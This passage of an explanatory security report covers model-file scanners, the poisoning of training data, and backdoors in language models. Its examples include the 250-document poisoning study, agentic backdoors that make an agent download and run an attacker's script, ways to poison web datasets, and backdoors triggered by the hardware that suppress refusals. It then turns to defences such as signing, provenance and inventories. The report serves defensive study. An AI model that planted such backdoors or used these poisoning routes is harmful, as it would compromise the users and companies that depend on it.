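ModelTracer missed so many attacks partly because it did not treat reading or writing files as suspicious. Fickling's result comes from an allowlist so short that almost every ordinary model contains something not on it.

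The 2026 percentages cover only the files that each scanner could read. ModelScan could not read 218 of the 1,051 files, including nine of the 92 malicious ones. It missed seven of the 83 malicious files it did read. A team that treated unreadable files as clean would therefore let through 16 of the 92 malicious files, or 17%. A scanner can also look for pickle data in different places from the software that loads the model. Seven test files exploited this difference, and none of the three older scanners could read any of them.

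DITTO has the best results in the table, but its developers also assembled the test. Most of their malicious files came from the 2025 collection, so the two studies are not independent. They also removed one file labeled malicious after finding that it was harmless, so even the labels need checking. DITTO found all 92 attacks, but its true miss rate could still be about 3%, and future attacks may differ from those in the test.

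DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on the language model it uses. The main results used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 attacks, while with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no errors. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO resisted this in a preliminary test, but that is weak evidence that it would resist an attacker who can keep trying. DITTO shows the steps behind each verdict, so a person can check them.

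### Five malicious models among 226,310

A scanner with a low false-alarm rate in tests can still produce mostly false alarms on a public hub, where almost every model is harmless. Suppose a scanner examines all 226,310 GGUF repositories, catches the five malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would raise about 226 false alarms, so only 5 of its 231 alerts, about 2%, would be correct.

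The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| Harmless repositories flagged (%) | False alarms | Alerts that are right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1,584 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 226 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 18 |
| 0.0022 | 5 | 50 |

The first row uses DITTO's rate as an illustration, although DITTO scans pickle files, not GGUF files. In its own test, about 93% of DITTO's alerts were right because nearly one file in eleven was malicious. With the same accuracy on the hub, 0.3% of its alerts would be right.

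The five malicious repositories Malspark found are also a minimum, since a scan can find only the kinds of attack it looks for. If there were actually 50 and the scanner with a 0.1% false-alarm rate caught them all, about 18% of its alerts would be correct.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a company that downloads 50 models a year would see a false alarm about once in 20 years and could investigate it thoroughly. At PickleScan's 28.7%, it would see about 14 a year, and staff might start to approve flagged models without checking them.

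A hub can reduce the work by grouping files that share a chat template. Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, but only 3,130 distinct chat templates. One person's review of a template could therefore resolve the alerts for every model that uses it. The hub would have to check again whenever a publisher changed the template.

### Loading a model safely

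Some defences don't require anyone to decide whether a model is malicious. Malspark's free tool, gguf-radar, can rebuild a GGUF file with the same weights but without the extra data at the end. A company could do this to every GGUF file it downloads and use a chat template that its own staff have reviewed. Together, these steps would have removed both parts of the Mir2k attack.

For other models, the company should prefer safetensors. Publishers who convert a model often leave the old pickle file beside the new one, so the company should set its software to load the safetensors version specifically. If only pickle is available, PyTorch's weights-only loader, which allows only a list of approved functions, is the safest common choice. Attackers might find a harmful way to combine those functions, but Qin and colleagues know of no such attack on PyTorch's list.

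In a sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle, Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% contained a model that the weights-only loader would block. Some libraries turn the loader off to keep their models working, so the company has to check for this in its libraries as well as its own code. If the company needs a model that the loader blocks, an engineer can load it once on an isolated machine and convert its weights to safetensors. Turning off the protection in production would expose the server every time it loaded the model.

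The company should leave trust_remote_code off unless somebody has read the Python files, and update the loading libraries when they have flaws like those Mascellino reported. It should also pin the exact revision it reviewed. Pinning would have kept out Mir2k's altered template.

Isolation limits the damage when these checks fail. The machine that first opens a model needs no customer data, cloud credentials or general internet access. Servers that download models from Hugging Face should not be able to upload to it. That restriction would have blocked the route that ARTEX's code used to send out stolen keys. These measures limit what a program in the model's files can reach, but they cannot remove behaviour hidden in the weights.

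## Poisoned training data and hidden model behaviour

A model can pass a scan of every file and still misbehave because of what it learned. If an attacker plants misleading tickets in the appliance company's training data, the model's weights change slightly, but the attack adds no program for a scanner to find.

### How changed examples alter a model

The training program repeatedly gives the model an example, measures the error in its answer, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error. A false example shifts the weights the wrong way, but correct examples of the same kind shift them back. An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general therefore usually has to corrupt a sizeable share of the data, and ordinary tests reveal that kind of damage. In the pedestrian-detection experiments by Zhang and colleagues, moving about 10% of the labels roughly doubled the share of pedestrians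 that the detector missed.

Clean training data does much less to counteract a backdoor. Suppose an attacker submits several hundred small refund claims that staff are likely to approve, and includes the phrase "copper kettle Tuesday" in each. Honest customers never write this phrase, so no other tickets weaken its association with refunds. The model can learn to grant refunds when the phrase appears and handle all other tickets as before. Each of the attacker's tickets accurately records what happened, so a check for false labels would not flag them.

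### Why a backdoored model passes its tests

Researchers judge a backdoor by two main measures. The attack success rate is how often the model does what the attacker wants when the input contains the trigger. Clean accuracy is how often the model handles inputs without the trigger correctly. If the support agent answers 180 of 200 ordinary questions correctly, its clean accuracy is 90%. If it approves 190 of 200 unjustified refunds when the request contains the phrase, the attack success rate is 95%. A tester should also try those 200 requests without the phrase, because a badly trained agent might approve many of them anyway.

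Only someone who knows or guesses the trigger can measure the attack success rate. An ordinary evaluation measures clean accuracy, which a careful attacker preserves. *PoisonForge* (2026) compared 12 poisoned models with their originals on three standard benchmarks. The scores differed by 1.0 percentage point on average, and by at most 3.4.

A bigger test set doesn't help much in finding a trigger. If the trigger appears by chance in one prompt in a million, a test with 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it.

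### The experiment with 250 documents

Until 2025, researchers mostly assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. This would make larger models harder to poison, because they train on more text. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per weight, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the data at random. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice as much text. They ran each combination three times, which produced 72 models.

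The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400–900 random tokens. The team measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. They had the models continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 in perplexity already meant noticeably worse text.

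The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, it worked at all four model sizes and perplexity rose by more than 200, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The table shows the 250 documents' share of the training text, and how many documents of the same average length an attacker would have needed to reach 0.1%.

| Model size (weights) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents (%) | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
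|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035 | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001 | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003 | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016 | 155,000 |

Although 250 documents were enough at all four model sizes, the effect was not equally strong. In Anthropic's published charts, 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400–500 in the others. With 500 documents, the increases were much closer across the four sizes.

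Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in two other settings. They continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, on data that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, although the attack required more of them when many arrived in the same batch. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

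The result has important limits. The largest model was small by current standards, and gibberish is easier to teach than behaviour useful to an attacker. The researchers placed the documents in the training data themselves, so the experiment did not test how hard it would be for an attacker to get them there. They also did not give the models with the gibberish backdoor the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, which might have weakened the backdoor.

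### Why a defender should count documents

When attackers need a fixed number of poisoned samples rather than a fixed percentage of the training data, a company can't protect itself by collecting more clean data. The extra data makes the poisoned samples harder to find without weakening their effect.

Suppose the appliance company has 100,000 tickets, 250 of them poisoned, and an employee reads 1,000 at random. The chance that the sample contains at least one poisoned ticket is about 92%. If the archive grows to 10 million tickets, with the same 250 poisoned and the same sample size, the chance falls to about 2.5%. If the sample does contain a poisoned ticket, the employee still has to recognise it as suspicious.

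Limits on each contributor should also be fixed counts rather than percentages. A rule that no customer may supply more than 1% of the training set allows 1,000 tickets in the smaller archive and 100,000 in the larger one. With a cap of 20 tickets per customer, an attacker would need at least 13 accounts to place 250 poisoned tickets, regardless of the archive's size.

Anthropic argues that the finding helps defenders more than attackers. An attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into a particular dataset, and one who could guarantee that a web page was included could make that page longer. Defenders also act after the attacker and can inspect both the data and the finished model. This argument is fair for web text but weak for the ticket archive, which accepts text from anyone by design.

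### More clean data and more harmful behaviour

*Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), a study of fine-tuning, supports the idea of a minimum number of poisoned examples, but the number varies. The backdoor made models answer "Michael" in German. Among 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned ones were enough for Qwen3-8B, but 400 were not. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the highest success rate in each run was between 42% and 62%, even among 400,000 clean examples. With only 500, adding clean examples eventually weakened the attack.

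Mixing clean examples into the poisoned data sometimes strengthened the hidden behaviour. The small model Gemma-3-4b-it never learned the behaviour from 15,000 poisoned examples alone, but a run with 2,500 poisoned and 97,500 clean examples reached 92%. A team that tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that the batch is harmless.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more dangerous backdoor, which made an agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it on the user's machine. The attacker could change the script at any time, so one backdoor could serve many purposes. The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 model from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into command-line agents.

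They tested two triggers. One was a row of ten unusual Japanese full stops, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might appear naturally on the computers of one target company. An attack counted as successful if the agent issued the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts at the same prompt.

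| Model size (weights) | Success with a file path (%) | Success with a planted string (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

Without a trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. The poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

The most effective poison was ordinary prose, such as a changelog or forum answer that mentioned the command as a normal step for such paths. Imitation conversations in which an assistant issued the command reached only 3.2% with the file-path trigger in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites the habit a model learns from conversations but does not correct the supposed fact it learns from prose.

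In this experiment, the 0.1% rate meant roughly 500,000 short poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues cut that to 2,500, the attack's success rate with the planted string fell to 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the 2025 study. A harmful action therefore seems to need much more poison than gibberish does, at least with that trigger, and the experiment does not show that 250 documents can take over an agent. They did not test the stronger file-path trigger at the lower rates.

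In their results, larger models were more vulnerable at the same percentage of poisoned data. Size may not be the only cause, since *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that sensitivity also depends on how far training has progressed.

### Getting poison into a web dataset

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could poison public datasets.

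The first attack exploits datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the images. When a listed domain expires, an attacker can buy it and serve different images to anyone who later downloads the dataset. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images. In a local simulation with LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the trained model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

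The second method targets Wikipedia, which publishes regular snapshots of its articles. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but a snapshot preserves whatever is there when the page is copied. Carlini and colleagues could predict that moment to within about 30 minutes in most cases. They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles with well-timed edits, though they made no edits themselves and acknowledged that limits on editing would lower the figure. They also looked for signs that anyone had used the expired-domain method and found none.

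Wikipedia is a tiny part of a modern training set, at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the data behind the open Olmo models. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore studied comments on ordinary web pages. They followed simulated comments through the process that prepares web text for training:

1. Of 181,857 pages from a public web crawl, 3.4% had a comment section.
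2. The program that extracts plain text kept 71.9% of the inserted comments.
3. Filters for format, language and quality kept 5.5% of the pages that still contained one.

Multiplying the three gives about 0.13%. An attacker who tried pages at random would have to visit around 190,000 to place 250 poisoned documents. One who tried only pages with comment sections would need about 6,300, which an automated program could easily visit. These figures are rough, because some sites would block such a program and other developers filter their data differently. They still weaken Anthropic's argument that access is the attacker's main obstacle, because posting comments doesn't require control over any website.

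### A backdoor that depends on the hardware

A backdoor's trigger can be something other than text, such as the machine running the model. The security company CertiK demonstrated such a backdoor in November 2026 and describes it in *Weight2Shell* (2026). Researchers connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to an altered Qwen model and typed "hello Mr Andersen". The agent opened the Calculator program when the model ran on a Mac, but only replied politely when the model ran on a server with an NVIDIA A100 chip. The weight files had identical fingerprints, and the model contained no code to identify the device.

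The difference came from arithmetic. Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. The format can represent some numbers below 2⁻¹²⁶, called subnormals, but not all systems handle them the same way. CertiK doubled 4,096 values of plus or minus 2⁻¹³⁰ on both machines. In every case, the A100 gave the correct answer, plus or minus 2⁻¹²⁹, and the Mac gave zero.

Such tiny numbers normally don't affect a model's answers, so CertiK trained the model so that they would. In each layer, many small units called neurons multiply one number by another that acts as a gate. If the gate is zero, the neuron contributes nothing. According to The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026), a tiny gate value stays above zero on the A100 but becomes zero on the Mac. The neuron is then active only on the A100, and training can attach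 a behaviour to it.

CertiK ran two experiments, reported in Antipov (2026), *Apple и NVIDIA по-разному считают одни и те же числа*. In the first, the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct refused all 20 test requests on both the Mac and the A100. The altered model still refused on the Mac, but none of its 20 answers on the A100 contained a standard refusal. Of 18 further requests, it refused 17 on the Mac and none on the A100. The automatic check detected only refusal phrases, so some answers without one may still have been useless to an attacker. The second experiment, the Calculator demonstration, used a smaller Qwen model, and the difference in behaviour persisted when CertiK changed the software that ran the model.

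*FloatDoor* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) presented a backdoor of this kind in June, before CertiK did, and it relies on much more common differences between platforms. Computers round numbers after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and chips often use different orders. The researchers first trained a model to magnify these differences into a clear internal signal, then trained it to act on the signal. Given identical requests, the model was three times as likely to write vulnerable code on the target platform as elsewhere. Its scores on two standard benchmarks were similar across platforms.

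A safety test therefore applies only to the set-up used to run it. If the appliance company tests its agent on an engineer's Mac but serves customers from NVIDIA chips, it should repeat the tests on those chips, with the same drivers, number format and serving software it uses for customers. Antipov relays CertiK's advice to retest whenever any of these changes. If a cloud provider spreads requests over several types of chip, the company needs to test each type or restrict the agent to the types it has tested.

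The company can also run the same prompts on two machines and compare the responses. Small differences in wording are normal, but a model that refuses 17 of 18 requests on one machine and none on the other needs investigation. Neither test would reliably detect hidden behaviour that requires both the hardware condition and a secret phrase.

### Checking sources and filtering data

Dataset publishers can defend against expired domains by recording a cryptographic hash of each image. The downloading program then discards any image whose hash has changed. Carlini and colleagues persuaded the maintainers of six datasets to add hashes, but the check can discard much of a dataset. Of 2.9 million images from one 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals. The check would have rejected the other 62%, which had usually changed for harmless reasons such as resizing.

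A hash only protects data against changes made after the publisher has recorded it. It would stop someone from editing the appliance company's old tickets, but not from opening new ones. For live data, a delay is more useful. Carlini and colleagues estimated that holding a Wikipedia snapshot for a day, instead of five minutes, would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. The company could leave new tickets out of training until its fraud team has had time to close suspicious accounts.

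Filtering works as a defence against poisoning only if poisoned text looks different from ordinary text. The filters in Graf and colleagues' study removed 94.5% of the pages with poisoned comments, but also 92.8% of the pages with natural comments, so they barely distinguished the two. This is unsurprising because the filters are designed to remove poor text, and a poisoned comment can be well written.

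Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In the same study, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims about brands. It therefore works better against the gibberish used in the 2025 experiment than against the plausible prose that Hu and colleagues used.

Even a much better filter would struggle to stop an attack that needs only a small, fixed number of poisoned documents. If 250 are enough, a filter that catches 99% of them forces the attacker to submit about 25,000. This is a useful obstacle on a ticket system, where 25,000 similar claims would attract attention, but a smaller one on the open web.

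Changing the training method may also help. Fine-tuning often counts only the model's errors in predicting answers. *PoisonForge* found that also counting its errors in predicting prompts made poisoning substantially less successful.

### Searching a finished model

A company that downloads a model cannot inspect its training data, so it has to look for a backdoor in the model itself. One approach is to search for the trigger, but trying every possibility is practical only for the shortest triggers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and 1,000 tests a second, a computer could try every one-word trigger in 50 seconds, but trying every three-word trigger would take about 4,000 years.

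People searching for hidden triggers therefore need clues. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the blogger zxsimon looked for inputs on which a suspect model's predictions differed most from those of the original model. The resulting candidate phrases revealed no interesting behaviour, although later methods that also compared the two models worked better. Such comparisons require a clean original, which the appliance company has for its own fine-tuned agent but may not have for a model from a stranger.

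A search for hidden behaviour also needs a way to recognise it. Gibberish and strange commands are obvious, but slightly insecure code is not. A search run on the wrong hardware might find nothing.

Another approach is to inspect the model's internal activity, the numbers that its layers produce while it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier trained to distinguish two kinds of activity, such as those during honest and deceptive answers. If a backdoored model produces the deceptive kind when it is about to misbehave, the probe can flag this even if defenders don't know the trigger. But zxsimon points out that this depends on the model having learned something like a general state of defection. Editing the weights directly to link a phrase to an action may not create such a state. Hu and colleagues' agents may not have one either, if they had learned to treat the command as a normal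 step.

Neither approach yet has a test like those for pickle scanners, which measure detection and false-alarm rates on a shared set of models. Souly and colleagues leave backdoor detection to future work, and Hu and colleagues discuss defences without measuring any. A company that buys a detection tool should ask for both rates, measured on backdoors that the vendor did not make and could not study in advance. Such evidence matters because a model may behave perfectly on every prompt that a customer tries, according to *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by the security vendor AISLE.

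### Training the backdoor out

If a company suspects a backdoor but cannot find it, it can train the model further on clean data and hope that the unwanted behaviour fades. The results so far vary widely:

- Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor slowly weakened during at least 1,700 further training steps. How fast it weakened depended on how they had planted it.
- Graf and colleagues used poison to make models prefer one brand to another. In their largest model, clean instruction training cut the effect from 19 percentage points to 2.6. In their smallest, it fell only from 18.6 to 7.4.
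- Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last.

A likely reason for the difference is that clean training corrects only the behaviour its examples bring out. Ordinary conversations may well affect how a model compares products, but they rarely contain the attacker's file path, so nothing in them contradicts the hidden rule. Further training is therefore a poor defence against an attacker who has chosen a rare trigger, and the company cannot confirm that it worked without knowing the trigger.

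Starting again is more reliable. The appliance company can go back to the open-weight model it first downloaded and repeat the fine-tuning without the suspicious tickets, which costs far less than training a language model from scratch. This removes a backdoor that came from the tickets if the company leaves out enough of the poisoned ones, but it doesn't remove a backdoor that was already in the downloaded model. The company must also have kept the original model and know which tickets went into each version.

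In the meantime, the company can limit the damage a hidden behaviour could do. Hu and colleagues consider checks on an agent's actions more practical than guaranteeing clean data, because every version of their attack has to end with the same kind of command. A program outside the model could block that command whatever the trigger was. For the support agent, requiring a person to approve large refunds would leave an attacker little to gain from using the phrase "copper kettle Tuesday".

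## Inventories, signatures and records of origin

To retrain its support agent without the poisoned tickets, the appliance company needs an inventory of what went into each version. Anyone who relies on the inventory or the model also needs a way to check that nobody has altered it.

### Signing one release

Suppose the company has just trained version 7 of the support model, and its foreign offices will run copies on their own servers. The release is a folder containing the weights, a configuration file and a chat template. With Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, the company's build system would sign the release as follows:

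1. Hash the files. The release job computes each file's hash with a function such as SHA-256. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one.
2. List the hashes. The job writes every file's name and hash in a short document called a manifest.
3. Prove who is signing. The job creates a temporary pair of keys, one private and one public. It shows Sigstore a token from the build system that identifies the release workflow, and Sigstore issues a certificate linking the public key to that workflow. The certificate lasts about ten minutes.
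4. Sign. The job signs the manifest with the private key, then discards the key.
5. Log the signature. Sigstore adds an entry to a public log, which anyone can read and nobody can quietly edit. The entry's time shows that the job signed while its certificate was valid.

An office's server then hashes the files it downloaded and compares the results with the manifest. It verifies the signature and the log entry, and confirms that the certificate names the company's release workflow.

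That last check is easy to leave out. An attacker can use Sigstore to sign a tampered model under their own name, and the signature will be valid. The server therefore needs the expected signer's name in advance, from a source other than the download page. It should also check the version number, because an old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature.

A model's signed manifest has to cover every file in the model's folder. If it listed only the weights, an attacker could change the chat template without invalidating the signature. OpenSSF's model-signing tool, which reached version 1.0 in April 2025, hashes all the files in the folder and signs the list of hashes.

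The public log helps the company as well as its users. If the company regularly searches the log for its own name, it can find signatures it did not make.

Before this, publishers on Hugging Face could sign with GPG, an older system in which the signer keeps a private key for years. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google paper by Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), reports that few did, probably because managing keys is laborious and prone to accidents, and because signing slows down uploads. Sigstore's temporary keys remove most of the work of looking after keys. But signing doesn't protect users whose software never checks the signature, so a count of signed models would overstate how many people it protects.

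Signatures may not stay trustworthy for as long as companies keep their models, because British officials have confirmed a new discovery that affects algorithms already in use. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) reports that the officials would not name the algorithms and saw no immediate threat. NIST (2026) remains confident in its post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers, and urges organisations to adopt them faster. The company should therefore plan to use a post-quantum algorithm to re-sign the models it keeps.

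### Recording how a model was made

The signed manifest identifies the signer and the exact contents of the files, but not how the company made them. The build system can record this in an attestation, a signed statement about how, where or from what an artifact was made or tested. An attestation about origin is usually called provenance. For version 7, the provenance would contain the hashes of the finished model, the original download and the ticket archive, along with the commit of the training code and the name of the system that ran the job.

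Google had used such records for its own software for about a decade. It built its internal system, Binary Authorization for Borg, to stop any one person from making an unapproved change to running code. In 2021 Google published a public version, called Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), and soon gave it to OpenSSF. The white paper that Evans and Shorov announced discusses extending both SLSA and Sigstore to machine learning.

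SLSA has three levels for the build process, above a level 0 with no requirements:

| Build level | Requirement | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The producer supplies provenance | Anyone who can change the model can rewrite the record |
| 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the provenance | Someone can interfere with the job while it runs |
| 3 | The platform isolates each run and keeps the signing key out of the job's reach | A properly isolated job can start from bad code or data |

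The higher levels are hard to reach for models. An ordinary build follows a script and is cheap to repeat. Training is long and expensive, and Chaudhuri and colleagues say it is often a series of improvised steps across several systems, with no single record of them all. Many training libraries also let engineers add data or code to a running job, and specialised chips make the job harder to isolate.

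In 2024 Google was starting to sign provenance for its models, linking each one to the service account that trained it. It was also exploring whether it could use its storage logs to identify the data a model had used. Logs are more reliable than a list that the training team writes from memory, but they only show that a job opened a file. The job might have discarded half the records before training on the rest, so the team still has to record its filters.

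A user who doubts the origin of ordinary software can sometimes rebuild it and compare hashes. This rarely works for a large model, because small differences in rounding and timing during training change the weights. A second training run might produce a model with the same test scores but a different hash, which would neither confirm nor disprove the recorded origin, so the user has to trust the platform that signed the record.

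Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest signing stable datasets much like software, but expect that records written continuously, such as search logs, may need a more specialised approach. The company's ticket archive is also written continuously. The company could freeze a copy before each training run and hash it. However, deleting a ticket later at a customer's request would change the copy's hash, so it would be better to hash each ticket separately and sign the list of hashes. The company could then still verify the remaining tickets.

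### What the checks miss

A valid signature proves who signed a file and that the file has not changed since. It does not prove that the file is harmless. The table assumes that an office's server checks both the signature and the provenance of version 7:

| What goes wrong | Signature check | Provenance check |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the chat template after the release | Detects it | Detects it, if the record covers the template |
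| A stranger signs a doctored model | Detects it, if the server knows whose signature to expect | Detects it, if the server knows which build system to expect |
| An attacker makes the release job fetch code from a lookalike repository | Misses it | Detects it, if the record lists the repository and the server compares the name |
| An attacker takes over the build platform and its signing | Misses it | Misses it |
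| An attacker opens poisoned tickets before training | Misses it | Misses it |

An attacker who controls the release system does not need to forge anything, as LiteLLM's users found in October when the project's own pipeline signed a malicious version. Provenance would not expose the poisoned tickets, because it would accurately record that the company trained on that copy of the archive, with that code, on that date. When somebody later discovers the poison, the record can help identify which models were trained on it.

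### What goes into an AI inventory

Security teams already keep inventories of ordinary software. The newest general guidance is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners published on 29 July. Eight of its 17 fields describe each component, including its name, version, producer and hash. The other nine describe the inventory itself, such as who wrote it and with which tool. Ten of the 17, including the hash and the author's signature, were not in the 2021 edition.

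CISA applies these fields to AI software too, but adds none for models or datasets. Those come from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), whose May guidelines are the latest official minimum for an AI inventory, or AIBOM. They are voluntary, and they add to the ordinary SBOM fields. There are 50 elements in seven groups:

| Group | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the inventory, when, and with which tool |
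| System | 9 | Components, data flows, use of customers' data |
| Models | 13 | Hash, ancestry, training methods, licence |
| Datasets | 10 | Hash, origin, sensitivity, labelling tools |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Libraries, and a link to a hardware inventory |
| Security | 4 | Controls such as input filters, known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Resistance to manipulation, time in service |

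The working group considered including an element for how much an AI system can decide on its own, but left it out, partly because countries may deal with autonomy differently. This leaves a gap for the support agent, since the harm a bad model can do depends largely on what the agent may do without approval. The company can partly fill this gap by listing the agent's database access among the system's data flows.

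CISA names two widely used formats, SPDX and CycloneDX. Both began with software and later added AI: CycloneDX in 2023 and SPDX in 2024. In CycloneDX, a model is a component of type "machine-learning-model", and a dataset is a component of type "data". A short extract from the inventory for version 7 might contain the following, with the hashes cut to a few characters:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
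| Model name and version | Support model, version 7 |
| Model producer | The appliance company |
| Model hash (SHA-256) | 3fa9…c21e |
| Ancestry | Fine-tuned from an open-weight model with hash 88d0…07b4 |
| Fine-tuning dataset | Customer tickets to 30 September 2026, hash 5be1…e9aa |
| Dataset origin | Closed tickets from the company's support system |
| Dataset sensitivity | Contains personal data |
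| Original model's training data | Unknown |

The last entry is more useful than a blank, which could mean that the inventory's author either doesn't know something or is withholding it. CISA wants authors to state which. The appliance company doesn't know what the original developer trained on. If the developer marked the same element as withheld in its own inventory, the company could at least ask for it.

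### Complete and correct inventories

The number of elements an inventory fills in, out of 50, is a poor measure of its quality, though a program can easily count it. If something goes wrong with the original model, an inventory that fills in 30 elements, including every hash and every ancestor, would be far more useful than one that fills in 45 but omits the original model's hash.

An inventory could follow the guidance and still miss an attack. The G7 guidelines accept a hash of the weights, the model file or other related files. CISA lets authors leave out files that contain no code, though they may include configuration files that matter for security. An author could therefore hash the weights and omit a separate chat template, which an attacker might change. The company should list every file that affects the model's behaviour, including the settings that control how much of each data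 source goes into training.

Correctness is harder to check. CISA believes that tools have improved so much since 2021 that recipients can expect accurate data. This is more plausible for software than for models. A scanner can find packages in a finished program that the inventory omits, but no scanner can work out from a model's weights which tickets it learned from. Those entries can only be as accurate as the records kept during training. The author's signature only protects the inventory from later changes and doesn't show that the entries were correct when it was signed.

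Omissions matter most when a company uses inventories to decide that it is safe. CISA wants a recipient who can't find a vulnerable component in a product's inventory to be able to conclude that the product is unaffected. Suppose five products contain a vulnerable component. If each inventory has a 98% chance of listing it, and the omissions are independent, the company has a 90% chance of finding all five. If each inventory has a 90% chance, that falls to 59%. Omissions are often not independent, since one faulty tool may leave the same component out of every inventory.

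### Attesting a test result

Sometimes a buyer wants proof of how a model performed in a test. Suppose a supplier offers the appliance company a new model and says the model refuses 98% of requests for strangers' records. The supplier won't release the weights before a sale. An outside tester has suitable questions but won't show them to the supplier, who could train the model on them.

Chaudhuri and colleagues mention the option of running such tests in a trusted execution environment and signing the results. This is a protected part of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or change what is running there. It could work like this:

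1. The tester's program starts in the protected environment. The processor hashes the program and signs a report with a key that the manufacturer built in.
2. The supplier and the tester check the report to confirm that the right program is running. The supplier then sends the encrypted model, and the tester sends the encrypted questions.
3. The program decrypts both inside the environment, hashes them and runs the test.
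4. It signs a statement that links the model's hash, the questions' hash and the score.
5. The appliance company verifies the statement. When the model arrives, the company checks that it has the hash in the statement.

The attestation lets the buyer verify the score without trusting the supplier, and neither party has to reveal its secrets to the other. But the buyer still has to judge whether the test questions are adequate. If none of them includes a backdoored model's hidden trigger, the model will pass and the attestation will still report its score correctly.

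A supplier could also run the test many times and show only the best result. Suppose a weak model's answers vary enough that it reaches the required score in one run out of ten. In 20 independent runs, it has an 88% chance of passing at least once, and the attestation for a passing run would be genuine. The tester can prevent this by logging each run before it starts and publishing all the scores.

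Some backdoors work only on certain chips, so the company should also repeat part of the test on its own servers. If the supplier offers the model only over the internet, the company has no file to hash, so the supplier would also have to run the live service in protected hardware and attest which model is answering. All of this depends on the processor's protection, which researchers have broken on several chips, sometimes with physical access to the machine.

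### Finding everything a bad component touched

Suppose the company discovers that an attacker opened several hundred poisoned tickets in September. It has five models, and their inventories show where each came from:

| Model | Made from |
|---|---|
| Support model 6 | The open-weight model, and tickets to August |
| Support model 7 | The open-weight model, and tickets to September |
| Call summariser | A small model trained to imitate support model 7 |
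| Returns classifier | A different open model, and returns that support model 7 labelled |
| Manual search | The open-weight model, and product manuals |

A short program can do the search. It starts with the hash of the September tickets and finds every item that lists it, which is only support model 7. It then looks for anything made from that model and finds the call summariser and the returns classifier. It repeats this until it finds nothing new, then lists the products that use the affected models. Support model 6 and the manual search are unaffected, so the company can leave them running. If the open-weight model had been bad, the same search would have returned all five.

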